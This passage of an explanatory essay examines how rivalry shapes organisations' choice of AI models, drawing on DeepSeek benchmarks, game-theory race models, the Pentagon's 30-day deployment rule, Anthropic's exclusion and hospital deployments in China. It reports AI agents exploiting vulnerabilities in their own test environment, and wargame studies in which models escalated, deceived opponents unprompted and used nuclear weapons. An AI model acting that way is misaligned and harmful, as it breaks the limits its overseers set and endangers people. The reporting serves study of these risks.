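# How competition shapes the choice of AI model size and capability in high-stakes deployments

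## What is being chosen, and why rivals matter

An organisation that wants to use artificial intelligence usually picks an existing model rather than building its own. Most often it picks a large language model, a program that produces text, code or commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models range from small ones that fit on a single machine to frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their day. Armies, hospitals, banks and security teams all face this choice, and they consider their rivals when making it. An army wants to know what the opposing army is fielding, and a bank wants to know what its competitors have bought.

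Race dynamics occur when each actor moves faster, or accepts more risk, because its rivals might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, counts them among the conditions that make every other risk worse, because they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. That leaves open which systems the pressure favours. "The biggest" would be an ambiguous answer, because "bigger" has at least six meanings, and in practice a system can be bigger in one sense but not in another.

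### Six meanings of a bigger model

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the learned numbers that make it up. Three models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 show how little we can infer from that number. The figures below come from two of the company's technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), except for training compute, which is calculated from the rows above it.

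| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | older | older | newer (September 2026) |
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 13 billion | 49 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Rough training compute (V4-Pro = 100) | 26 | 100 | 45 |
| Software tasks solved (DeepSWE v1.1) | 54.4% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
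| Factual questions answered correctly, before final tuning (SimpleQA-Verified) | 30.1% | 55.2% | 42.3% |

All three are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model splits most of each layer into separate blocks of parameters, the "experts", and runs only a few of them for any one token. In V4.1-Flash each layer has 384 of these blocks plus one that always runs, and a routing step picks six of the 384. Total parameters therefore govern how much memory the model needs: at half a byte each, 552 billion fill about 276 gigabytes and 1.6 trillion fill 800. Active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through, govern how much arithmetic each token costs. V4.1-Flash has almost twice the total of V4-Flash, yet it activates fewer parameters while it reads. (Even the total is a matter of bookkeeping. The 552 billion leaves out another 196 billion in a lookup memory.)

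Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that it is proportional to active parameters times training tokens. By that estimate, V4.1-Flash needed less than half as much compute as V4-Pro, though it trained on over a third more data. The true gap may be narrower, because the rule doesn't count later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

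Inference compute, the computation used each time a model runs, can vary even when the model stays the same. Users of V4-Flash and V4-Pro, for example, can set how many tokens of intermediate reasoning to allow before the answer. On a 2026 mathematics competition, the small V4-Flash scored 94.8% at its maximum setting, while the large V4-Pro scored 31.7% with reasoning switched off. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests plain facts, V4-Pro scored 45.0% without reasoning, while V4-Flash scored at most 34.1% at any setting. Extra reasoning can make up for smaller size when the answer can be worked out, but it helps much less when the answer is a fact the smaller model never stored.

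More reasoning also has diminishing returns. Raising V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increases its DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2% but uses roughly two and a half times as many output tokens. Most of that gain occurs by the time the setting reaches 60–80.

Some buyers, including the Pentagon, treat newness as a criterion in its own right. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is newer than its V4-Pro and has about a third of the parameters. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash from 14 September 2026 until a V4.1-Pro appeared. A customer who had spent the summer testing V4-Pro over the internet would then be running a different, smaller model without having chosen it. Customers who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep it, because these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on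 their own machines. In October DeepSeek revised V4.1-Flash again at the same listed size, and Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* gives the company's DeepSWE score for the revision as 77.0.

Measured capability, which is what most people mean when they call one model stronger than another, depends on the test. V4.1-Flash clearly beats V4-Pro on software work but loses to it on factual recall. It slightly outscores Claude Opus 5, a much more expensive model from the American company Anthropic, on DeepSWE (74.2% against 74.0%), but falls far behind it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of tasks requiring expert scientific knowledge (31.2% against 51.8%). Measured capability also depends on the surrounding software. V4.1-Flash's DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% when DeepSeek's engineers ran the same model with different programs for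 feeding it instructions and tools.

Results also depend on who runs the test. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early third-party evidence pointed to better performance for the price rather than a clear lead in intelligence. In its own report, DeepSeek concedes that the model has no clear lead on the hardest problems. A buyer's request for "the most capable model" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the test and who ran it.

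### What a high-stakes user weighs

A deployment is high-stakes when errors can kill people, compromise security or lose large sums of money. This depends on the use rather than the model, since the same system may draft a canteen menu in one office and rank missile warnings in another. The stakes depend mostly on how bad the worst error would be, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

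Accuracy on the task comes first, but an accurate model can still be unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports results for the October revision of V4.1-Flash on Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the facts. The model answered 43% of the questions correctly, among the best results for open-weight models, but ranked near the bottom of the benchmark because it was poor at declining questions it could not answer. This hardly matters to a student looking for ideas, but a doctor checking a dose would probably prefer a less knowledgeable model that declines to answer when it lacks the facts.

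Delay alone can decide which model is chosen. DeepSeek says its own service on Huawei chips has a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and an output speed of 138 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, an article from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. At that speed, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes over a minute, which is acceptable for a fraud investigator but too slow for a system that has to stop an incoming drone.

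Even when lives are at risk, cost limits how many cases a model can review and how often a second run can check the first. A million output tokens cost $0.60 off-peak with V4.1-Flash and $25 with Claude Opus 5.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model in its own building sends no records to an outside company, but it has to secure and update the system itself. The model's own behaviour can also be a security risk. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training runs in which AI agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities in the test environment around them.

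Competition from a rival most directly reduces the time available for testing. V4.1-Flash saves memory by reconstructing some of its internal state approximately. Its designers saw no systematic loss of quality in their own tests, but they warn that the shortcut may still degrade the model in untested boundary cases. An organisation with unusual inputs has to look for those cases itself, which takes weeks or months, and a competitor may already be using the new model during that time.

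### Two agencies and one decision

Suppose two rival agencies must each choose between a smaller model they have tested well and a new frontier model they have hardly tested. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one agency's payoffs (higher is better) in two versions of the situation, and the other agency's payoffs mirror them.

| This agency chooses | Rival chooses | Errors hurt only the other side | Errors hurt the user too |
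|---|---|---|---|
| tested | tested | 3 | 3 |
| new | tested | 4 | 2 |
| tested | new | 0 | 0 |
| new | new | 1 | 1 |

In the version where errors hurt only the other side, the agency gets 4 from the new model and 3 from the tested one when its rival picks the tested model. When the rival picks the new model, the agency gets 1 from the new model and nothing from the tested one. The new model dominates because it is better in both cases, so the agency does not need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both choose the new model and get 1, though both could have had 3 by choosing the tested one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

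If the user bears the harm from its own errors, the 4 becomes a 2. The new model is still the better reply to a rival with the new model (1 against 0), but against a rival with the tested model, the tested one now yields 3 and the new one only 2. Each side's best reply is now to match the other's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. The agency therefore has to estimate the probability *p* that its rival chooses the tested model. On average, the tested model yields 3*p*, and the new one yields 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The tested model is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 50%.

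The threshold rises as the lone user of the new model gains more. If that user got 2.8 instead of 2, the agency would need to be more than 83% sure that its rival would choose the tested model. At 3 or above, no amount of confidence would give the agency a reason to prefer the tested model.

The numbers are invented, but both versions follow from the same three assumptions. Doing the job with a tested model is worth 3, having the better system adds 1 to the side that has it and takes 1 from the other, and an untested model's errors take 2 from whoever they hit. The gain of 1 is a positional advantage, meaning that it comes from being ahead and disappears when both sides have the same system. The result is the prisoner's dilemma if the errors hit only the rival, and the stag hunt if they hit both sides and a second untested model adds no further damage. Risks like the one in the stag hunt,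 which harm all competitors no matter who causes them, are shared hazards.

Under the same arithmetic, the dilemma disappears in two other cases. If the errors harm only the user, the tested model is the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true if the errors harm both sides and two untested models do twice the damage of one. So the outcome depends at least as much on who bears the harm as on how strong the rivalry is, and in real deployments this is often hard to establish in advance.

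*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic games, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead while a rival state makes the same decision, with payoffs ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. The scenario does not prove that real ministers face those payoffs, and the same risk can often be described as several different games. When the researchers had an AI model sort about 1,600 catalogued AI risks, it classified 604 as involving real strategic interaction, and each of those fitted three different games on average. The sorting was inclusive by design, but the ambiguity is probably real, because the payoffs in a rivalry are seldom clearly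 specified.

The example omits gains that remain when both sides have them. A model that reads scans better helps patients at two competing hospitals, and if that benefit raised the outcome above 3 when both choose the new model, rivalry would push both hospitals towards a good result. The example also treats "new", "large" and "untested" as one property, though V4.1-Flash shows that they can be separated. Where being ahead means answering sooner or running more copies, the small model has the advantage, and competition pushes both sides towards it. Most formal race models also describe developers racing to build AI, so their results do not automatically apply to organisations choosing what to deploy.

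People who study these rivalries disagree mainly about which payoffs are realistic. On the arms-race account, each actor does best by fielding the strongest system, whatever the others do, because of the advantage it gives over rivals. In that case, reassurance achieves nothing, and actors would slow down only if the payoffs changed, for instance through liability or enforceable limits.

On the coordination account, actors would hold back if they were confident that others would too, but they lack grounds for that confidence, such as a way to check which model a rival is using and how long the rival tested it.

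Critics of both accounts doubt that the newest or strongest model gives a large advantage over a rival, because much of the benefit may come from fitting a model to the work and training the people who use it. Some add that talk of a race can itself cause haste.

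## The Pentagon's rule on deploying the newest models

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense, signed a six-page memorandum that makes speed of access to the newest AI models a main criterion for buying them. The administration calls the department the Department of War, although only Congress can officially change the name (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Few official documents tie rivalry to the choice of model so directly. Enough has happened since to check how far the department followed the rule.

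### What Hegseth ordered

In the memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He doesn't name a rival country or describe a rival's system. He argues for speed even though he claims the United States already leads its adversaries in putting AI to military use.

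Hegseth writes in the memo that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". He tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the department's AI work, to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers so that their latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release. He makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Read strictly, this order binds only that office and its suppliers, so a commander who keeps using an older model breaks no rule. But other parts of the memo put similar pressure on units. The office has to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI faces a review of its funding.

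The rule covers a model's age but not its size. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026 in three versions, according to DW: Sol, its strongest model; Terra, a mid-range model for everyday tasks; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. All three belong to the same generation, so a 30-day rule gives no reason to pick one over another. A buyer who applied the rule to DeepSeek's models would have replaced V4-Pro with the much smaller V4.1-Flash. Hegseth seems to assume that newer models are better, since he describes frontier models as "becoming smarter and more robust every day".

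Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive non-statutory requirements, meaning those that Congress has not written into law. In principle, these include the department's own testing policies. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate, which are the formal approvals a system needs before it may run on a military network.

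The department's principles for responsible AI are even easier to set aside than its formal policies. They come from a 2021 memo that calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring of military AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction". The board could not waive AI provisions that became law. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees wrote AI governance and model oversight into their drafts of the 2026 defence bill.

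Hegseth makes two more demands, both unrelated to capability. He gives the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning that a model should answer truthfully without what he calls ideological tuning. This too is "a primary procurement criterion", and he does not explain which criterion takes priority if the newest model scores badly on objectivity. He also wants every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military uses.

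Work on the objectivity demand has moved slowly. The 90-day deadline passed on 9 April. On 20 October the department's contracting office issued templates for buyers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relied on a report by the trade outlet DefenseScoop. The templates implement a parallel White House order on "truth-seeking" and neutral models, and mostly require suppliers to provide documentation. The demand about lawful use led to a court case.

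### How quickly the models arrived

The 30-day rule is easiest to check on GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Under the memo, it should serve "all classification levels", but most people use a version for sensitive unclassified work.

| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Delay | Within 30 days? |
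|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | about 4 months | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | late April 2026 | about 8 weeks | no |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | same day | none | yes, by Google's account |
| GPT-5.4 generation (ChatGPT Mil) | June 2026 or earlier | 31 August 2026 | at least 2 months | no |
| Grok for Government | version not stated | 31 August 2026 | unknown | unknown |
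| Claude | several versions | never | – | no |

The April date comes from Salcedo (2026), *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*. The eight-week figure comes from a Google executive quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), who cited being "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers" as a sign of speed. Some military users had tried Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks before that. If a preview counts as deployment, the delay was shorter and may have been close to 30 days.

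The evidence for the same-day release is weaker. It comes from AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a Google-sponsored article in which a Google manager calls the release "unheard of in the national security enterprise". The claim is plausible because Google separates military users from the public with software rather than a physically separate data centre, so it can reuse existing approvals. Still, the one model that clearly met the deadline came from Google's Flash line, the lighter and faster of its two main lines.

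OpenAI took longer. The department announced in February that ChatGPT was coming. In June an OpenAI manager promised it for July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026), but it went live on 31 August. By then its model was no longer OpenAI's newest. DefenseScoop identifies the model as "5.4 Terra", with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow "soon". OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6, and federal agencies had been able to use GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud since June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*. The planned replacement is the mid-range version of its generation, so the department, which has the largest workforce in the US government, was not due to get OpenAI's strongest model either.

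Reports conflict on when the department added Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. In February Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that the department had added it three days before Christmas, but officials seem to have only signed an agreement at that point. JTNC, a Pentagon office that reposted the news in February, still listed Grok as due in "early 2026", and the department announced the launch on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT's.

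Much of the delay came from security work, which a former defence official called "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a closed environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Approvals elsewhere in the department can be far slower. According to ExecutiveGov, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Chief Digital and AI Office, has said that an authorisation to operate can take up to two years, by which time the software may be out of date.

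None of this security work measures how often a model gets a military question wrong, so a platform can meet a strict security standard while hosting a model whose error rate on logistics tables nobody has checked. A 30-day criterion therefore also favors suppliers that already have an approved cloud, which has little to do with whose model is best.

A newer order, which President Trump signed in June, could ease the conflict between speed and testing. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government 30 days before release. If suppliers take part, the department would have up to 60 days to test a model before Hegseth's deadline. But the order is about cybersecurity risks, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to check how well a model plans a convoy.

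Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026) that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by late August, including people who logged in only once. In June Hegseth put the total at 1.3 million users and 77 million prompts, an average of about 59 prompts per user over six months, or ten a month. The department's website listed 1.6 million users that same month. The department's chief data officer called the growth "organic", but Hegseth had told every member of the department in December to log in and use the platform immediately, and the Navy had ordered its commands to move to it by 30 April. Usage matters because Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". Counting logins is much easier than measuring impact, but high usage doesn't show that the tool gives correct answers.

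Most of this work is paperwork. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the platform's models in combat, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too good a connection for combat. Models that run on board a drone have to be small for the same reason. GenAI.mil is therefore good evidence of how fast the department can deploy a model, but most of the high-stakes uses are elsewhere. One is Agent Network, a project from the same memo meant to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Few dates for models on classified networks are public, so it is hard to tell whether the department follows the 30-day rule where mistakes would do the most harm.

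### The exclusion of Anthropic

The department planned to include Claude in GenAI.mil. Anthropic, Claude's maker, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being allowed to use it for all lawful purposes, and talks broke down.

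On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label that officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

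Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, a district judge in San Francisco set aside one designation, partly because its statute covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks meets that definition. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

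Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, as reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so it evidently found the model useful despite its objection.

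The department put control over how it uses the models it buys ahead of capability when it gave up Claude, a frontier model, rather than accept Anthropic's two limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that this weakens the United States in its competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a ban. The department could answer that an army needs to know its tools will work when it gives a lawful order, and that a supplier able to retrain a model can change what the model refuses in the middle of a war. That is a real concern, but it applies to every model that a supplier updates remotely, including those that arrive within 30 days of release.

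OpenAI has stayed on the platform with limits that look similar on paper. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Yet OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", and it's unclear how to reconcile the two statements. Perhaps the department regards the excluded uses as unlawful or already against its policy, in which case OpenAI gave up nothing it wanted. Or perhaps the quarrel with Anthropic was about who decides in a doubtful case.

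### What the Chinese military has been buying

American officials usually have China in mind as the rival. The best public evidence on its military's use of language models comes from procurement notices, patents and research papers. Reuters reviewed hundreds of these for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) and found a dozen tenders from that year in which People's Liberation Army units referred to DeepSeek's models, but only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours.

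A tender lists what a unit hopes to buy, and a patent may describe something nobody has built. Reuters could not confirm that all of these products existed. The 48-second claim also covers only the speed of the assessments, not their quality.

American export controls keep the most powerful Nvidia chips from Chinese buyers. Reuters found signs that military researchers still used restricted Nvidia hardware, and that more contractors were advertising systems built on Huawei's chips. For a buyer who is short of chips, a model that does more with less computation is more useful than a slightly stronger one that needs a data centre. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models suit that buyer. They are also open-weight, so a military can keep running its own copy whatever the supplier does.

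The two militaries face different limits. The Pentagon has plenty of computing power but has fought with a supplier over terms of use, while Chinese units can choose freely among open-weight models but have too few of the best chips. So even if each side worries about the other, they needn't choose the same kind of model. The tenders also do little to show that a 30-day deadline is necessary. They suggest that Chinese units want to use AI widely, but not that a two-month-old model would put an American unit at a disadvantage.

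### Whether haste is worth the errors

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk, so his claim is an uncertain judgement.

The best case for the rule is that slow approval wastes time. Michael said at the strategy's launch that "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media & Research, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). If approval takes two years, soldiers get a model that the public has long abandoned, and they may well paste their work into a commercial chatbot instead, which is worse for security. An old model also makes mistakes, often more than a new one. Field use also reveals faults that no laboratory test would find, and Hegseth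 wants feedback from operators "within days not years".

The military has also reported saving time with AI tools. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months, according to congressional testimony cited in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). An agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, the team's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

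These gains are large, and would be worth having even if the true figures were half as good. But the figures come from the department's own officials, who gave no error rates. They also compare having a model with having none, whereas the 30-day rule is about having this month's model instead of one from last winter. Nobody has published that comparison for a military task. The leader of the 101st Airborne project instead credited sitting in a tent with the people who knew the work.

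If the newer model is worth *b* more per day than the older one, and skipping some tests brings it into use *d* days sooner, the gain is *b* × *d*. The expected loss is *q* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that those tests would have caught a serious fault that the older model lacks, and *L* is the loss if the fault goes unnoticed. Skipping the tests is worthwhile when *b* × *d* is greater than *q* × *L*. For example, if the newer model saves an office $1,000 a day and arrives 60 days sooner, the gain is $60,000. If there is a 10% chance that the tests would have caught such a fault, skipping them is worthwhile as long as the fault would cost less than $600,000.

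The numbers are invented, but most paperwork probably passes this test, since someone notices a wrong travel form and corrects it, while a strike on the wrong building fails by a wide margin. Rivalry raises *b*, because a day behind an enemy may lead to deaths, but *L* still varies enormously between uses. Hegseth's sentence applies the same rule to all of them, which is its main weakness.

The size of *q* depends on reliability, which improves less evenly than capability. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In late 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the figures were 2 hours 42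 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore looked far stronger at the 50% rate but was slightly weaker at 80%.

METR's estimates have wide margins of error, its tasks are mostly software work, and later models have longer horizons at both success rates. Even so, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to a buyer. Someone who wants a research assistant can use the 50% figure, because a failed attempt does little harm and can be repeated. A military planner would want a success rate much higher than 80%, which still means failing one task in five. Errors also add up. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole plan right only about 60% of the time.

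In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks. They repeated the same task to see whether the outcome changed, reworded the instructions, made the tools fail, and checked whether an agent's confidence matched its success. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This counts against Hegseth's assumption that models grow "more robust every day" at least as fast as they grow smarter. But it doesn't show that older models are safer, because a newer model that is no more consistent than its predecessor can still be the better choice if it's right more often.

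Rapid deployment is easier to defend if someone watches for errors afterwards, but the GAO's report of 14 October suggests that this monitoring may be lacking. The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said that its requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The understaffing also can't simply be blamed on the January memo. But Hegseth's approach relies on finding faults while systems are in use, which requires staff to look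 for them.

Simulated crises offer striking evidence on alignment. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play the leaders of eight fictional nations. Each turn, every leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in 14-turn simulations that began with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are long out of date, but that comparison still bears on the memo because that training is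 a large part of alignment in practice.

Payne repeated the exercise with much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The models reasoned with some skill about their opponents and deceived them without being told to. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to give way, however badly it was losing.

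The two experiments had different rules, and Payne's games began with nuclear rivals in a crisis, so the results don't show that newer models are more warlike. A model playing a president in a game may also behave differently from one that drafts options for a real commander, who can reject them. No military has said it plans to let a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Payne's result for GPT-5.2 is more useful to someone who has to approve a model. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and looked like the safest of the three models, but when games had a fixed deadline, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have approved it as cautious. Extra checks like the fixed-deadline games are the first to be dropped when the newest model has to be in use within a month.

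## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Many Chinese hospitals adopted a new model faster than the Pentagon usually has, although they had no 30-day rule. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, on 10 February, the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University announced that it was using a DeepSeek model. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what China's 100 top-ranked hospitals had published about DeepSeek by late June 2025 and found no earlier deployment.

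### A month of announcements

Jiang and colleagues counted 58 deployments in 48 of the 100 hospitals. Thirty-three hospitals announced 37 of these deployments within a month of the first. (The paper's abstract gives 37 hospitals, but the fuller results show that some had more than one deployment.) The numbers rose just as fast outside the top 100. Shen reports in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, put the total at over 830 by June, including 445 tertiary hospitals (the highest of China's three levels). These totals rest largely on hospitals' own announcements, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone uses the model.

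Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned an assessment before use, 13 gave the results, and 5 named risks and measures against them. None explained which cases the hospital had tested or how it had scored the answers. A hospital may have tested its model without reporting it, but it could hardly have relied on other people's tests, because only two of the 27 studies in the review came out before April, the first on 28 February.

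Much of the intended use was high-stakes. Hospitals wanted 35 of the deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or drugs. They also wanted help with more routine work, such as drafting records (29) and coordinating appointments (28).

Hospitals that published results reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while researchers who compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. The cases were different, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals exaggerated. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases, and in a study that size one case changes the score by almost five points. These limitations don't as easily explain why 13 of the 27 studies warned of inappropriate recommendations when only one of the 58 hospital announcements did.

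### Full-size and distilled versions

A hospital that chose DeepSeek also had to choose a model size. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also published distilled versions, which are smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it trained further on R1's answers. A hospital with the 32-billion-parameter version is running an Alibaba Qwen model trained to imitate R1.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, recorded which versions of DeepSeek hospitals disclosed between January and March 2025. Of 17 leading hospitals, 6 disclosed a version, of which 5 ran the full model and 1 ran the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers also looked at ten other early adopters. The paper's text and its hospital-by-hospital list disagree about those ten, and the table below follows the list. The costs in the table are the researchers'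 estimates, and the memory figures cover only the space the parameters take up on the AI chips.

| Version | Memory at 8 bits per parameter | 64 GB cards needed | Yearly cost (yuan) | Leading hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 671 billion | 671 GB | 11 | 2 million or more | 5 | 2 |
| Distilled, 70 billion | 70 GB | 2 | 400,000–1 million | 0 | 3, plus 1 with both distilled sizes |
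| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 GB | 1 | 100,000–300,000 | 1 | 4, plus 1 with both distilled sizes |

At eight-bit precision, each parameter takes one byte, so a model needs about a gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters. R1 activates only about 37 billion parameters for each token, but all 671 billion have to be in memory.

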